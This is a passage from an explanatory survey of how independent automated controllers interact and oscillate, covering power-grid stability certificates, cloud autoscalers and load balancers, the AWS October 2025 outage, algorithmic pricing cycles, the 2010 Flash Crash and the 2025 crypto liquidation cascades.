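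The method's weakness is that the impedance on the other side of the terminals includes every device already connected. Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues point out in *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices* (2026) that engineers must repeat the measurement whenever they add a device. Great Britain's transmission grid already has close to 10,000 wind turbines, compared with a few hundred conventional generators.

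### Passivity

A device is *passive* if it never puts out more energy than it has taken in. More exactly, its stored energy never rises faster than energy enters through its terminals. Resistors and capacitors are both passive; a capacitor can only return energy it has stored. If every device on a network is passive and there are some losses, an oscillation has no source of energy and dies out. This holds for any number of devices and any size of response, so makers can certify each device separately.

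For small disturbances, passivity concerns the energy of the disturbance itself. The 4-kilowatt converter always draws power, but it is not passive in this sense because its negative resistance adds energy to any slow swing in the voltage. A device with one pair of terminals is passive if it is stable and the resistive part of its impedance is not negative at any frequency.

Many useful devices fail the passivity test. Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems*, write that passivity can be hard for converters to satisfy over the whole frequency range, although some grid codes already require it over part of the range. Vorobev and colleagues examined a common type of grid-forming inverter, a converter that sets its own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's. It failed the test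 at low frequencies regardless of its droop settings, which determine how far it lowers its frequency or voltage as its output rises.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a device is harmful, so researchers have looked for less strict conditions. One approach uses a passivity index, which measures how far a device exceeds or falls short of the requirement. A surplus in one part of the system can make up for a shortfall in another. *Passivity-Based Decentralized Stability Criterion and Active-Damping Design for DC Microgrids* (2026) describes a procedure for small direct-current grids in which the operator calculates the index that adjustable devices must reach. The manufacturers certify that their devices reach it, without disclosing their designs.

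Vorobev and colleagues instead use a different mathematical transformation for each frequency range and apply it to both the devices and the power lines. If the transformed devices and lines both pass a test similar to passivity, engineers can connect the devices anywhere in a network of any layout, as long as the ratio of resistance to reactance in its lines stays within given limits.

They used a standard simulated grid with 39 connection points to show why such a guarantee is needed. They replaced its ten generators with ten inverters and tried 200 of the more than 20 million possible placements. With a frequency droop of 5%, 192 placements were unstable. At 4%, 164 of a new set of 200 were unstable. The inverters had the same settings throughout each set, so stability depended on their locations.

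As the settings get safer, unstable placements become rarer and harder to find by trial. If 1% of placements were unstable, 200 random trials would miss all of them about 13% of the time. If 0.1% were unstable, the trials would miss them about 82% of the time. Vorobev and colleagues certified a considerably wider range of droop settings with their best transformation than with their earlier one. The certificates apply to small disturbances around a given operating point, and extending them to cover changes in voltage and power output is still a research question.

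### Secret controller designs

Most of these tools require information that competing firms don't share. Even Bristol's λ compares two gains, one with the other controller on and one with it off. A firm can measure the gain with the other controller on by making small changes and waiting for the system to settle. To measure the gain with it off, the firm has to persuade the other firm to switch off its controller, or wait for an outage. Checking for fixed modes requires a model of the whole controlled system.

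Grid operators face the same secrecy, because vendors usually supply a compiled simulation program that engineers can run but not read. *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology for Voltage Source Converters* (2026) says that detailed models are unavailable in "all practical industrial cases". According to Huang and colleagues, operators often work hard to reproduce an oscillation in simulation after it has happened, but still largely cannot predict one.

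Black-box identification avoids part of this problem. An engineer can scan the compiled program or a physical device at many frequencies to obtain its admittance without learning how the controller works. Vorobev and colleagues' test needs only that scan, so a vendor could prove compatibility without disclosing its design. However, they validated the test in simulation with a published inverter model, not with commercial devices whose software is secret.

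A scan describes the device at one operating point, but a solar farm's operating point changes with its output throughout the day. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to predict impedance at unscanned operating points. *Scalable Impedance Identification of Diverse IBRs via Cluster-Specialized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier network, trained on one grid-following inverter, could not predict the impedance of other control types without a large amount of new data. The paper's method groups similar inverters and trains a specialized network for each group. *FedAvgIm* (2026) applies federated learning, in which several sites train a shared model without pooling their raw data. If a predicted impedance is inaccurate, a certificate based on it may be wrong.

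These methods also depend on access to the terminals where devices connect to a power grid, because engineers can measure voltage and current there. Cloud programs and pricing software have no standard equivalent of these terminals, and their rules often include thresholds that a small test signal would never reach. In Ford's example, company A could vary its load and measure how company B's program changed the processor speed. But other customers' loads might disturb the readings, and B could change the program the next day.

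## Why do cloud autoscalers and load balancers oscillate?

An autoscaler is a program that adds or removes computing capacity as demand changes. Many autoscalers act only when a measurement crosses a threshold, and badly placed thresholds can make one oscillate with no other controller involved. *Auto-scaling Web Applications in Clouds* (Qu, Calheiros and Buyya, 2016) gives the example of an autoscaler that adds a server above 70% utilization and removes one below 50%. If a single server is 71% busy, the autoscaler adds a second. Each server is then 35.5% busy, so the autoscaler removes one, and the remaining server is 71% busy again.

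### How far apart the thresholds must be

Suppose demand is constant and the servers share it equally. If n servers are just above the upper threshold U, adding one lowers their utilization to n/(n + 1) × U. The autoscaler will leave the new server in place only if this is above the lower threshold L, so the rule is

L < n/(n + 1) × U

Removing a server leads to the same rule. If the load on each of n + 1 servers is just below L, removing one raises the load on each of the remaining n to about (n + 1)/n × L, which has to stay below U.

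| Servers at 71% | Utilization after adding one | Lower threshold must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5% | 35% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 63.6% |

With thresholds of 70% and 50%, only fleets of one or two servers flap. The gap between the thresholds must therefore be wide enough for the smallest fleet. An application that shrinks to one server at night needs its lower threshold set below 35%, although 63% would be low enough for ten servers.

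A short test can easily miss the fault because a two-server fleet oscillates only while the total work would fill between 1.4 and 1.5 servers. Below 1.4, the autoscaler doesn't add a third server, and above 1.5, it keeps the one it added.

This swing never grows beyond one server, but Qu and colleagues note that such oscillation wastes resources and causes more breaches of performance targets. Many autoscalers wait a fixed cooldown period between actions, which slows the oscillation but, as Qu and colleagues point out, doesn't correct badly chosen thresholds.

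Adding a second autoscaler can make a fleet oscillate even if it was safe with one. Suppose two programs with the same thresholds manage a fleet of three servers and act at the same moment. When the servers are 71% busy, each program adds one, and the resulting five servers are 42.6% busy. Each program then removes one, returning the fleet to three. Either program alone would have stopped at four servers. With two such programs, the fraction in the rule becomes n/(n + 2), so the fleet needs at least six servers to be safe.

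### The Kubernetes replica formula

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running applications on clusters of machines. It runs each application as a number of copies, or replicas, in units called pods. Its Horizontal Pod Autoscaler changes the number of pods with a formula instead of a pair of thresholds:

desired replicas = current replicas × current metric / target metric

In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 replicas run at 90% processor utilization, and the target is 75%. The formula gives 50 × 90/75 = 60, so the autoscaler adds ten replicas. When the result is not a whole number, the autoscaler rounds it up.

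Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the documentation for version 1.36, lists these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Time between calculations | 15 seconds |
| Tolerance | no change if the metric is within 10% of its target |
| Fastest growth | double the pods or add four every 15 seconds, whichever is more |
| Waiting time before growth | none |
| Fastest reduction | 100% of the pods every 15 seconds, down to the set minimum |
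| Window before reduction | 5 minutes, using the highest number recommended in that time |

If demand is constant and the measurements are up to date, the formula corrects the whole error in one step. If the error is measured as a ratio rather than a difference, the formula acts like a controller with a gain of 1 in the earlier model of delay. With one extra round of delay, that model's limit on gain is also 1, so a measurement one round old is enough to keep an oscillation going forever.

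Suppose the application has 50 replicas and needs 60, and each calculation uses the previous round's utilization. The autoscaler goes from 50 to 60 and then to 72, because the second calculation still uses the old figure of 90%. Without the default window, the replica count would go 50, 60, 72, 72, 60, 50 and repeat every six rounds, or 90 seconds. With two rounds of delay, the swing would grow.

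The 10% tolerance doesn't prevent this, because the errors are larger than 10%. The five-minute window prevents it by keeping the application at 72 replicas until the high recommendation is five minutes old, then letting it settle at 60. The owner pays for 12 unnecessary replicas for about five minutes.

When Kubernetes is about to add pods, it also counts those not yet ready as using no processor time, which reduces the number it adds. Otherwise, it could repeatedly add pods for the same load while earlier ones were still starting.

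### Combining horizontal and vertical autoscalers

The Vertical Pod Autoscaler changes the size of each pod instead of the number of pods. It adjusts the pod's *request*, the amount of processor time or memory that Kubernetes reserves for it. The horizontal autoscaler is part of Kubernetes itself, while the vertical one is an independent community project. Gardener, a project for managing Kubernetes clusters, warns that the two can form a feedback loop if both act on processor use.

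The loop arises because both autoscalers change utilization, which is a pod's usage divided by its request. The horizontal autoscaler responds to this ratio by changing the usage per pod. The vertical autoscaler responds to that usage by changing the request, which changes the ratio again.

By default, the vertical autoscaler sets the request to cover 90% of the usage levels it has observed, plus a margin of 15%. If usage is steady, the request is 1.15 times the usage, so utilization is 1/1.15, or 87%. Suppose the horizontal autoscaler's target is 75%. It multiplies the number of pods by 87/75, or 1.16. Each pod then has less work, so the vertical autoscaler reduces the requests until utilization is back at 87%, and the horizontal autoscaler adds pods again. Ten pods become 12, 14, 17 and then 20, although the total work has not changed. This continues until the application reaches its maximum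 number of pods or the pods reach their minimum size.

The drift reverses if the implied utilization is below the target. If the owner raised the safety margin to 100%, each request would be twice the usage, and utilization would settle at 50%. With a target of 75%, ten pods would become 7, 5, 4, 3 and then 2, where rounding up would stop the decline. Each of the two remaining pods would be five times as large as each original pod.

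At the default settings and with steady usage, the 10% tolerance prevents the drift only for targets between about 79% and 97%. The examples in the Kubernetes documentation use 60%, a target that would increase the number of pods by 45% a round. Owners can now set the tolerance separately for each application, and a narrower tolerance would prevent the drift for fewer targets. Real usage varies, so average utilization is usually lower than 87%, and the direction of drift depends on the pattern of demand as well as the settings.

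A round may take much longer than 15 seconds because the vertical autoscaler also counts older usage, giving it less weight as it ages. The owner would probably notice a slow increase in pods without any increase in traffic.

Gardener recommends giving the horizontal autoscaler a target for absolute usage, such as two processors per pod, so that the size of the request no longer enters the formula. The horizontal autoscaler still affects the vertical one, but there is no loop because the vertical one no longer affects it. *Known limitations*, part of the vertical autoscaler's documentation, is stricter. It advises against using both autoscalers on the same processor or memory metric and suggests separate metrics.

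### Why load balancers herd

A load balancer that sends each request to the least busy server needs to know how busy the servers are. *Balanced allocation* (2026) notes that a balancer with servers around the world cannot have perfect information about all of them, and that some of its information may be stale. Constantly sharing exact figures also uses a lot of resources. Brooker (2012) describes the temptation to let each source of requests use a cached copy of the figures and refresh it periodically. This causes herding, where requests keep going to a server that was quiet when the copy was made.

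Suppose 20 load balancers distribute a total of 1,000 requests a second among 100 servers, and all of them receive the same load report every five seconds. If every balancer chooses the least busy server in the report, that server gets all 5,000 requests before the next report arrives, instead of an equal share of 50. The next report shows that server as the busiest, so all the balancers switch to another one. Adding more balancers doesn't help, because they all use the same report and the same rule.

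The crowd is much smaller if, for each request, the balancer picks two servers at random and chooses the one that was less busy in the report. The least busy of the 100 servers is in 2% of these pairs, so it receives about 100 requests before the next report, twice its equal share. The busiest server receives none, because it loses every comparison. If the balancer compared ten servers each time, the least busy one would receive ten times its share. The number of servers compared works rather like a gain, and a lower gain is safer when the information is old.

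Michael Mitzenmacher analyzed this trade-off in *How useful is old information?* (2000). In his model, tasks arrive at random, take random amounts of time and are assigned to servers based on queue lengths from T seconds ago. Sending each task to the server with the shortest reported queue beats picking a server at random if the information is not too old. With older information, this strategy can make waiting times much worse, while picking two servers at random and using the one with the shorter reported queue works well over a wide range of conditions.

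### Load balancers and controllers inside servers

Up-to-date information about queues can also mislead a load balancer if another controller affects how fast they empty. Nylander, Thelander Andrén and colleagues (2018), in *Cloud Application Predictability through Integrated Load-Balancing and Service Time Control*, simulated this problem in an application with one load balancer and five identical servers. Each server had a controller that could leave out optional parts of a response when the server was short of capacity, a technique called *brownout*. Each controller's target was a 95th-percentile response time of 1 second for requests that received the optional content.

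The simulated load was 400 requests a second for 50 seconds, 1,500 a second for the next 50, and then 400 again. Optional content took an average of 14 milliseconds to compute, and the mandatory part took 0.2. If each server can do one second of work per second, the five servers could include optional content in about 88% of responses at the lower load and about 22% at the higher one. The controllers therefore had to reduce that share sharply when the load rose.

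The researchers ran the simulation 20 times to compare two ways of choosing a server. Sending each request to the shortest queue, which engineers usually consider one of the best methods, produced more variable response times than choosing a server at random, especially during the heavy load.

Nylander and colleagues attribute this to the delay between two decisions. The load balancer chooses a server when a request arrives, but the server decides whether to include optional content only after the request has waited in its queue. A queue may be short only because its server has just left out a lot of content. If the balancer then sends more requests there, the server has to leave out even more, while other servers have spare capacity.

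Balancing by response time has a related problem. The controllers hold response times near the target, so a badly overloaded server can appear as fast as a lightly loaded one, and the balancer can't tell them apart. The researchers say this applies to any technique that limits response times, including rejecting excess requests.

Their solution was to design the controllers together. Requests wait in a single queue at the load balancer, which decides whether to include optional content when it sends a request to a server. Each server reports how many more requests to send it, and a third controller sets the targets for waiting and processing time. The researchers report less variable response times and more efficient use of the servers. Companies that buy the load balancer and the server software from different makers may not be able to make these changes.

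Google's *Managing Load*, a chapter in its guide for reliability engineers, describes a more extreme conflict at Dressy, a fictional online clothes shop. Dressy has three equally large regions, A, B and C. Its load balancer estimates how full each region is from its processor use. To prevent overload, the developers have separately enabled load shedding, so a server returns errors to new requests once its processor use reaches a limit.

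Region A reaches the limit slightly before the others. It rejects more and more requests, and because returning an error takes little work, its processor use stays constant while its traffic grows. The balancer calculates that region A needs less processor time per request and sends it more traffic. Ten minutes later, region A is receiving 400 requests a second and the other two only 40 each. Processor use per request appears ten times lower in region A, so the balancer calculates that all three regions are equally full, even though most customers sent to region A get an error.

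The traffic drifts to region A and stays there rather than oscillating. Google suggests making the balancer count each error as 120% processor use, so that region A looks overloaded. The developers could have done this from the start if anyone had examined the two systems together.

Google warns of another such loop between load balancing and autoscaling. The load balancer sends users to the nearest location with available capacity. The autoscaler then adds capacity there, so the balancer sends more users to it. Eventually all the capacity may be in one location, and if that location fails, the others are too small to take over.

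A load balancer and an autoscaler may interfere with each other even when they respond at different speeds. In a talk, *Control issues in warehouse-scale datacenters*, Google engineer Wilkes (2014) gives response times of a few seconds for placing load and a few tens of seconds for changing the number of workers, plus some signaling delay. With extra delay, the faster loop could still be correcting when the slower one acts. Wilkes also mentions cascading failures, such as the Gmail outage of February 24, 2009, in which moving load away from a busy cluster overloads the next one.

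### The AWS disruption of October 2025

Flapping health checks were part of a long disruption in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says it began at 11:48 PM Pacific time on October 19, 2025, with an error in DNS, the internet's address directory. Three independent copies of one program kept the DNS entries for DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. One copy fell far behind and replaced a new plan for these entries with an old one. It had checked only once, before it started, that its plan was the newer one, and that check was out of date by the time it made the change. Another copy then deleted the old plan, which left DynamoDB's regional address empty.

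Engineers had restored the DNS information by 2:25 AM. But the program that manages AWS's physical servers depended on DynamoDB, and it now had so many servers to re-register that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Customers could not reliably start new virtual servers (instances) until engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the program. By 5:28 AM, some launches were succeeding again.

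The new instances then had to wait for their network settings because the system that distributes them had a large backlog. By 6:21 AM, the delays were increasing. An instance could be running but not yet able to communicate properly.

AWS's Network Load Balancer has a separate health-checking system that regularly tests its nodes and the servers behind them. It removes any that fail from DNS and puts them back when they pass. From about 5:30 AM, some customers had more connection errors. The health-checking system was bringing new instances into service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the node and servers were healthy. The next check might pass, so the system kept removing nodes and servers from DNS and putting them back.

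The alternating results also increased the load on the health-checking system and slowed it down. The late checks triggered an automatic failover that removed capacity in whole availability zones (AWS's separate groups of data centers) from load balancers that used several zones. The measurement fault thus caused a real shortage of capacity for applications with more traffic than the remaining zones could handle, and their users got connection errors.

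AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover. All the healthy nodes and servers came back into service, and the connection errors stopped. The delays in distributing network settings did not return to normal until 10:36 AM, so the failover must have been causing most of the connection errors by the time engineers switched it off. They turned the failover back on at 2:09 PM, after the systems that launch instances had recovered.

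The same health checks affected other services. From 7:04 AM, instances used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, were terminated because of failed checks. Replacements were hard to launch, so AWS held back some of Lambda's less urgent work, and Lambda was short of capacity until 11:27 AM. Amazon Connect, a call-center service, depended on both the load balancers and Lambda, and some of its callers heard busy tones or silence.

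AWS built every part of this chain, so secrecy between competing firms did not cause the failure. The health checks depended on new instances having their network settings, and the failover depended on the checks being on time, but both conditions failed together. Even with access to all the systems, AWS took two hours and 44 minutes after detecting the problem to switch off the failover. AWS has since said it is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during such a failover.

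### Cases and measurements from other providers

When Niantic launched the game *Pokémon GO* in 2016, the interacting systems came from two companies, Niantic and Google. Traffic was nearly 50 times Niantic's most optimistic estimate. According to Google, more trouble followed when Niantic moved the game to Google's global load balancer. Niantic's servers became so slow that requests timed out, and the load balancer resent some of them. The app also retried failed requests, once immediately and then at constant intervals, so when the servers returned many errors at once, thousands of phones retried together.

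The phones' synchronized retries reached 20 times the previous worldwide peak. Reconnecting to unresponsive servers also strained Google's software so much that the load balancer lost half its worldwide capacity, which slowed the service for Google's other customers. Engineers moved the game to a separate group of load balancers and limited its traffic by hand. Niantic later made the app wait longer after each failure and vary the wait randomly.

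Cloud providers rarely publish enough detail to show how common such interactions are. AWS gives precise times for the 2025 disruption, but not how many nodes left DNS, how often the results alternated or how much capacity the failover removed. Google's example of load shedding misleading a load balancer uses an invented company. Both companies write mainly to explain a failure and how to prevent it, and neither account includes minor oscillations that engineers correct before customers notice.

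Flapping is easier to measure in simulations. Shyam and Bharti (2026), in *Intelligent Autonomous Orchestration for Distributed Cloud Resources using Complex-Stability Analysis*, report flapping rates of 18.5% for a simple threshold rule, 9.2% for a conventional feedback controller and 1.1% for their own method, which reduces the gain when its estimate of the phase margin is low. They simulated 50 virtual servers that took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to start. Virtual machines in commercial clouds usually take much longer, so these rates are a poor guide to how often real autoscalers flap.

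## What happens when pricing and trading algorithms react to one another?

Outsiders can watch pricing programs react to each other because shop prices are public, unlike cloud firms' control data. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an estimate that algorithms helped price about a third of Amazon's roughly 1,600 best-selling products in 2015. By 2018, the average product's price there reportedly changed every ten minutes.

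Prices set by programs like these can settle at a competitive level, settle at a high level, cycle up and down, or run away, as the two booksellers' prices did. The feedback loop is unstable only in the last two cases, though a steady high price may cost customers more than a cycle does.

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. A shop that charges p dollars while its rival charges r sells 100 − 2p + r units a day, so its most profitable price is (100 + r)/4. If both shops' programs keep applying this formula, their prices settle at $33.33, where neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone. Economists treat this as the competitive outcome. Each program raises its price by 25 cents for every dollar the other adds, so the loop gain is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. A $10 deviation shrinks to about 63 cents after each program has responded once.

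### Price cycles

Customers choosing between identical products mostly buy the cheapest, so many sellers set their programs to slightly undercut the lowest rival. If two programs each price $1 below the other, any cut by one leads to an equal cut by the other, so the loop gain is exactly 1. Nothing pushes the prices back up, and both fall by $2 a round until they reach the minimum their owners have set. If that minimum equals the sellers' cost, neither makes a profit.

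A seller can escape this price war by *resetting*, which means raising its price sharply once it gets too low and relying on the rival's program to follow. Suppose seller A's program resets to $20 whenever undercutting would take its price below $12, while seller B's program always undercuts. If they take turns, A's price goes 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 and back to 20, while B's goes 19, 17, 15, 13, 11 and back to 19. Eight of every ten price changes are cuts, yet the lowest price on offer averages $14.60, well above the $10 cost.

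Economists call this pattern an *Edgeworth cycle*. The price swings never grow, because A's two limits set their size, much as an autoscaler's thresholds set the size of its flapping. As with the booksellers' programs, testing each program alone against a fixed price would not reveal the cycle.

Musolff measured the effects of both kinds of rule on Amazon in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. Firms that started using repricing tools lowered their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. But when a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

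Musolff also modeled sellers who can choose only from the rules that repricing tools offer. In this model, the average price over a cycle equals the price a monopolist would charge. Cycling and prices could therefore rise considerably if the available tools stay the same. Cycling is still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller who uses a repricing tool.

The makers of pricing tools may steer sellers away from price wars. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that an independent toolmaker can gain from doing so, because more profitable clients are more likely to keep paying their subscriptions. Through default settings and advice, one toolmaker can influence many sellers who have never dealt with each other.

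Whether a cycle amounts to collusion is unsettled. *Detecting Edgeworth Cycles* (2021) notes that Edgeworth's 1925 account contains no hint of cooperation. Later theorists described their model of the cycle as a theory of tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement. But economists now usually reserve that term for sellers who monitor each other and punish price cuts, and neither behavior is prominent in Edgeworth cycles.

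### Programs that reprice at different speeds

Prices can also rise when one program updates its prices more often than another. In the two-shop example, suppose one shop reprices every hour and the other once a week. The slower shop knows that its rival will respond to any price it chooses, so cutting its price wins few extra sales. Its best choice is $35.71, and the faster shop responds with $33.93. Both prices are above the competitive $33.33, and both shops earn more than before, although the faster one gains more.

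*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple algorithms can raise prices without collusion. In a letter to the UK's competition regulator, MacKay and Brown describe five large US online retailers that update prices weekly, daily or within an hour. An earlier version of the paper compares their prices for the same products. The retailer with daily updates charged 10% more than the fastest one, and those with weekly updates charged about 30% more.

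The ranking fits the model, but a fast retailer may also be cheaper for other reasons, such as lower costs, so the price gaps alone can't show how much of the difference comes from speed. In *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, MacKay (2022) treats the higher prices as a distinct harm to consumers, caused by standard features of algorithms that large retailers already use.

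This is an unusual effect of time-scale separation, which means making one loop so much slower than another that each operates as if the other were settled. Engineers use it to keep loops from disturbing each other. Here the loops are stable, but the slower shop profits from knowing how the faster one will react.

### Stable high prices

If the two shops agreed to charge $50, each would earn $2,500 a day instead of the competitive $2,222. Either could then earn about $2,812, a gain of $312, by dropping its price to $37.50 while the other stayed at $50. But if the other shop returned to the competitive price for good the next day, the one that cut its price would lose $278 a day compared with the agreement, and within two days its losses would exceed the gain. Programs that respond quickly and reliably to price cuts can therefore keep prices high without any agreement.

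Some learning algorithms keep prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to, which economists call *algorithmic collusion*. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) cites simulations published in 2020 by Calvano and colleagues among the work showing that reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, can collude tacitly.

The same paper cites Assad and colleagues, who found that margins at German petrol stations rose by 38% after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. In local markets with two stations, prices rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests the increase came from the algorithms reacting to each other, since better demand forecasting should have helped a station that adopted the software alone.

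Pricing algorithms that learn don't always settle on high prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes a study in which prices depended on how shoppers search, and were higher when shoppers compared more products. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 review, notes that researchers still disagree about how large the threat is in real markets.

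High prices are also weak evidence of a collusive strategy. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two sellers whose programs estimate demand with a standard statistical method and maximize only their immediate profit. The sellers cannot collude in this model, and their prices converge to the competitive level in the long run. But both sellers' prices repeatedly rise to collusive levels for a while before price-cutting brings them down. An investigator who saw only one of these periods could mistake it for a stable arrangement.

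### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

Trading programs can react much faster than shops' pricing programs, and some respond to trading volume as well as price. On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities.

According to the report, the market was already volatile when a mutual fund company started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how soon it finished.

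This rule makes sense if high volume means many buyers are available, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade rapidly and hold most of what they buy only briefly, bought some of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster, which gave these traders more contracts to resell.

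A simple model shows when this loop would run away. If other trading stays constant and each contract the program sells leads to m trades within a minute, including the original sale, the loop gain is 0.09 × m.

| Trades caused by each contract sold | Loop gain | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | settles 22% above the level without the program |
| 6 | 0.54 | settles at 2.2 times that level |
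| 12 | 1.08 | grows by at least 8% a minute |

If a program sells 9% of all contracts traded, volume grows without limit once each sale causes more than about 11 trades. The day's totals can't show whether this happened. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that trading volume reached 14 times the size of the 75,000-contract order, but under the 9% rule total volume is always about 11 times the program's own sales, even if those sales cause no other trading. Volume and selling did feed back on each other, but the gain of that loop is unknown.

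Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, 16 high-frequency accounts traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, while their combined holdings changed by only 200 contracts. At the program's rate of 9% of trading volume, those trades alone would have required it to sell another 2,430 contracts. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

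The price of the E-mini had by then fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising.

The decisive change after the pause was the arrival of enough buyers to match the continued heavy selling. Kirilenko and colleagues grouped traders by their positions at the end of the day. Before the pause, those who finished as substantial sellers sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought, while substantial buyers bought only 49,665 more than they sold. In the 23 minutes after the pause, both figures were about 110,000.

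The pause applied only to the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many were sales by small investors who had left instructions to sell if the price fell, which is another way a falling price can produce more selling.

### Who caused the Flash Crash?

Waddell & Reed, the asset manager that placed the order, denied that it had caused the fall. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm says that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and that the price rose during its trade. The market may absorb such trades on a normal day, but buy orders were unusually scarce that afternoon. The price rise proves little, since the program was running during both the fall and the start of the recovery.

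High-frequency traders received much of the public blame. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. They found almost no statistically significant change in how the traders adjusted their holdings while the price was falling. They think the traders' ordinary strategy was harmful under these conditions.

That strategy was to take the last remaining orders at a price just before it moved, then place new orders at the next price. On the previous three days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the volume of sell orders that traded immediately, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before a price drop. In a calm market, this only makes a small price change happen a few milliseconds sooner, but in a falling market it uses up buy orders faster and raises the risk for the slower traders who normally place them. Those traders may then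 withdraw, which makes it easier for the price to fall again.

On May 6, high-frequency traders' share of those last 100 contracts fell to 39%, while the share of a broader group of traders using a mix of strategies rose from 21% to 34%. Blaming only the fastest firms would therefore miss many traders who behaved similarly.

The question is hard to settle because the trading records are confidential. Kirilenko and colleagues say other researchers are unlikely ever to verify their results, and the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after the team published its first findings. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account had not convinced everyone in the industry and suggested that the rapid passing of contracts might be a misleading clue.

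### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have a more direct loop between selling and price. Many of their customers trade *perpetual futures*, contracts that track the price of a currency and never expire. A trader betting on a rise might put up $1,000 to hold a position worth $10,000. A 10% price fall would wipe out that deposit, so the exchange runs a liquidation engine that closes the position when the deposit gets too small. Closing it means selling, which can lower the price enough to trigger the next liquidation.

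On October 10, 2025, the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese imports, and crypto prices crashed. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the largest one-day total in crypto's history. That figure comes from FTI Consulting and covers many exchanges with separate engines.

When ordinary liquidation can't cover the losses, an exchange may use *auto-deleveraging*, which forcibly closes the positions of traders on the winning side. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports that several major exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, did this on October 10 and 11. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts $2.047 billion of such closures on Hyperliquid, concentrated in a five-minute window. Closing a winning position against a losing one avoids another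 sale on the open market. But a trader who held the winning position to hedge against a fall loses that protection and may then sell something else.

Researchers had studied these mechanisms little. Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025) notes a lack of formal work on how robust such exchanges are when customers borrow heavily to trade, even though these customers account for much of the exchanges' business.

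The usual explanation of the crash is a chain reaction, in which each forced sale caused more forced sales. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, disputes this for Hyperliquid, whose public records show every forced trade. The loop gain is the dollar amount of new forced sales that each dollar of forced sales triggers by lowering the price. In the worst half hour, $1 billion of forced sales would have lowered the price by 3.3%, and each 1% fall triggered about $59 million of further sales. The original $1 billion would therefore have led to about $195 million of new sales, a loop gain of 0.195, compared with 0.03 the day before.

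With a gain of 0.195, the chain reaction adds only about 24% to the initial selling. Garcia Seuma concludes that most of the damage came from the initial shock, the number of positions close to their limits and the disappearance of buyers. Nearly 88% of the forced selling after the crash began happened within 30 minutes.

A second estimate in the same paper is less convincing. It treats the $644 million sold on the open market in the first half hour as the initial shock and compares it with the eventual total of $733 million, which implies a gain of about 0.12. Liquidation engines react within seconds, so any chain reaction inside that half hour would count as part of the initial shock, and this method could seriously underestimate the gain.

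Hyperliquid also had a backstop that took over failing positions without selling them on the open market. It absorbed 62.6% of the forced selling after the crash began, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute. If all the forced sales had reached the market and each dollar had moved the price by the same amount, the gain in the worst half hour would have been about 0.5, which is below 1 but enough to double the initial selling. Garcia Seuma predicts higher gains on exchanges without such a backstop.

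Garcia Seuma also tested the chain-reaction theory on earlier data. If the theory were right, price falls should grow more when the estimated loop gain is high beforehand. Garcia Seuma found no such relationship in 157 observations, which counts against using the gain as a warning sign. However, Hyperliquid's record of forced trades begins only in May 2025, so for all six earlier crashes Garcia Seuma had to estimate indirectly how much selling a fall would trigger.

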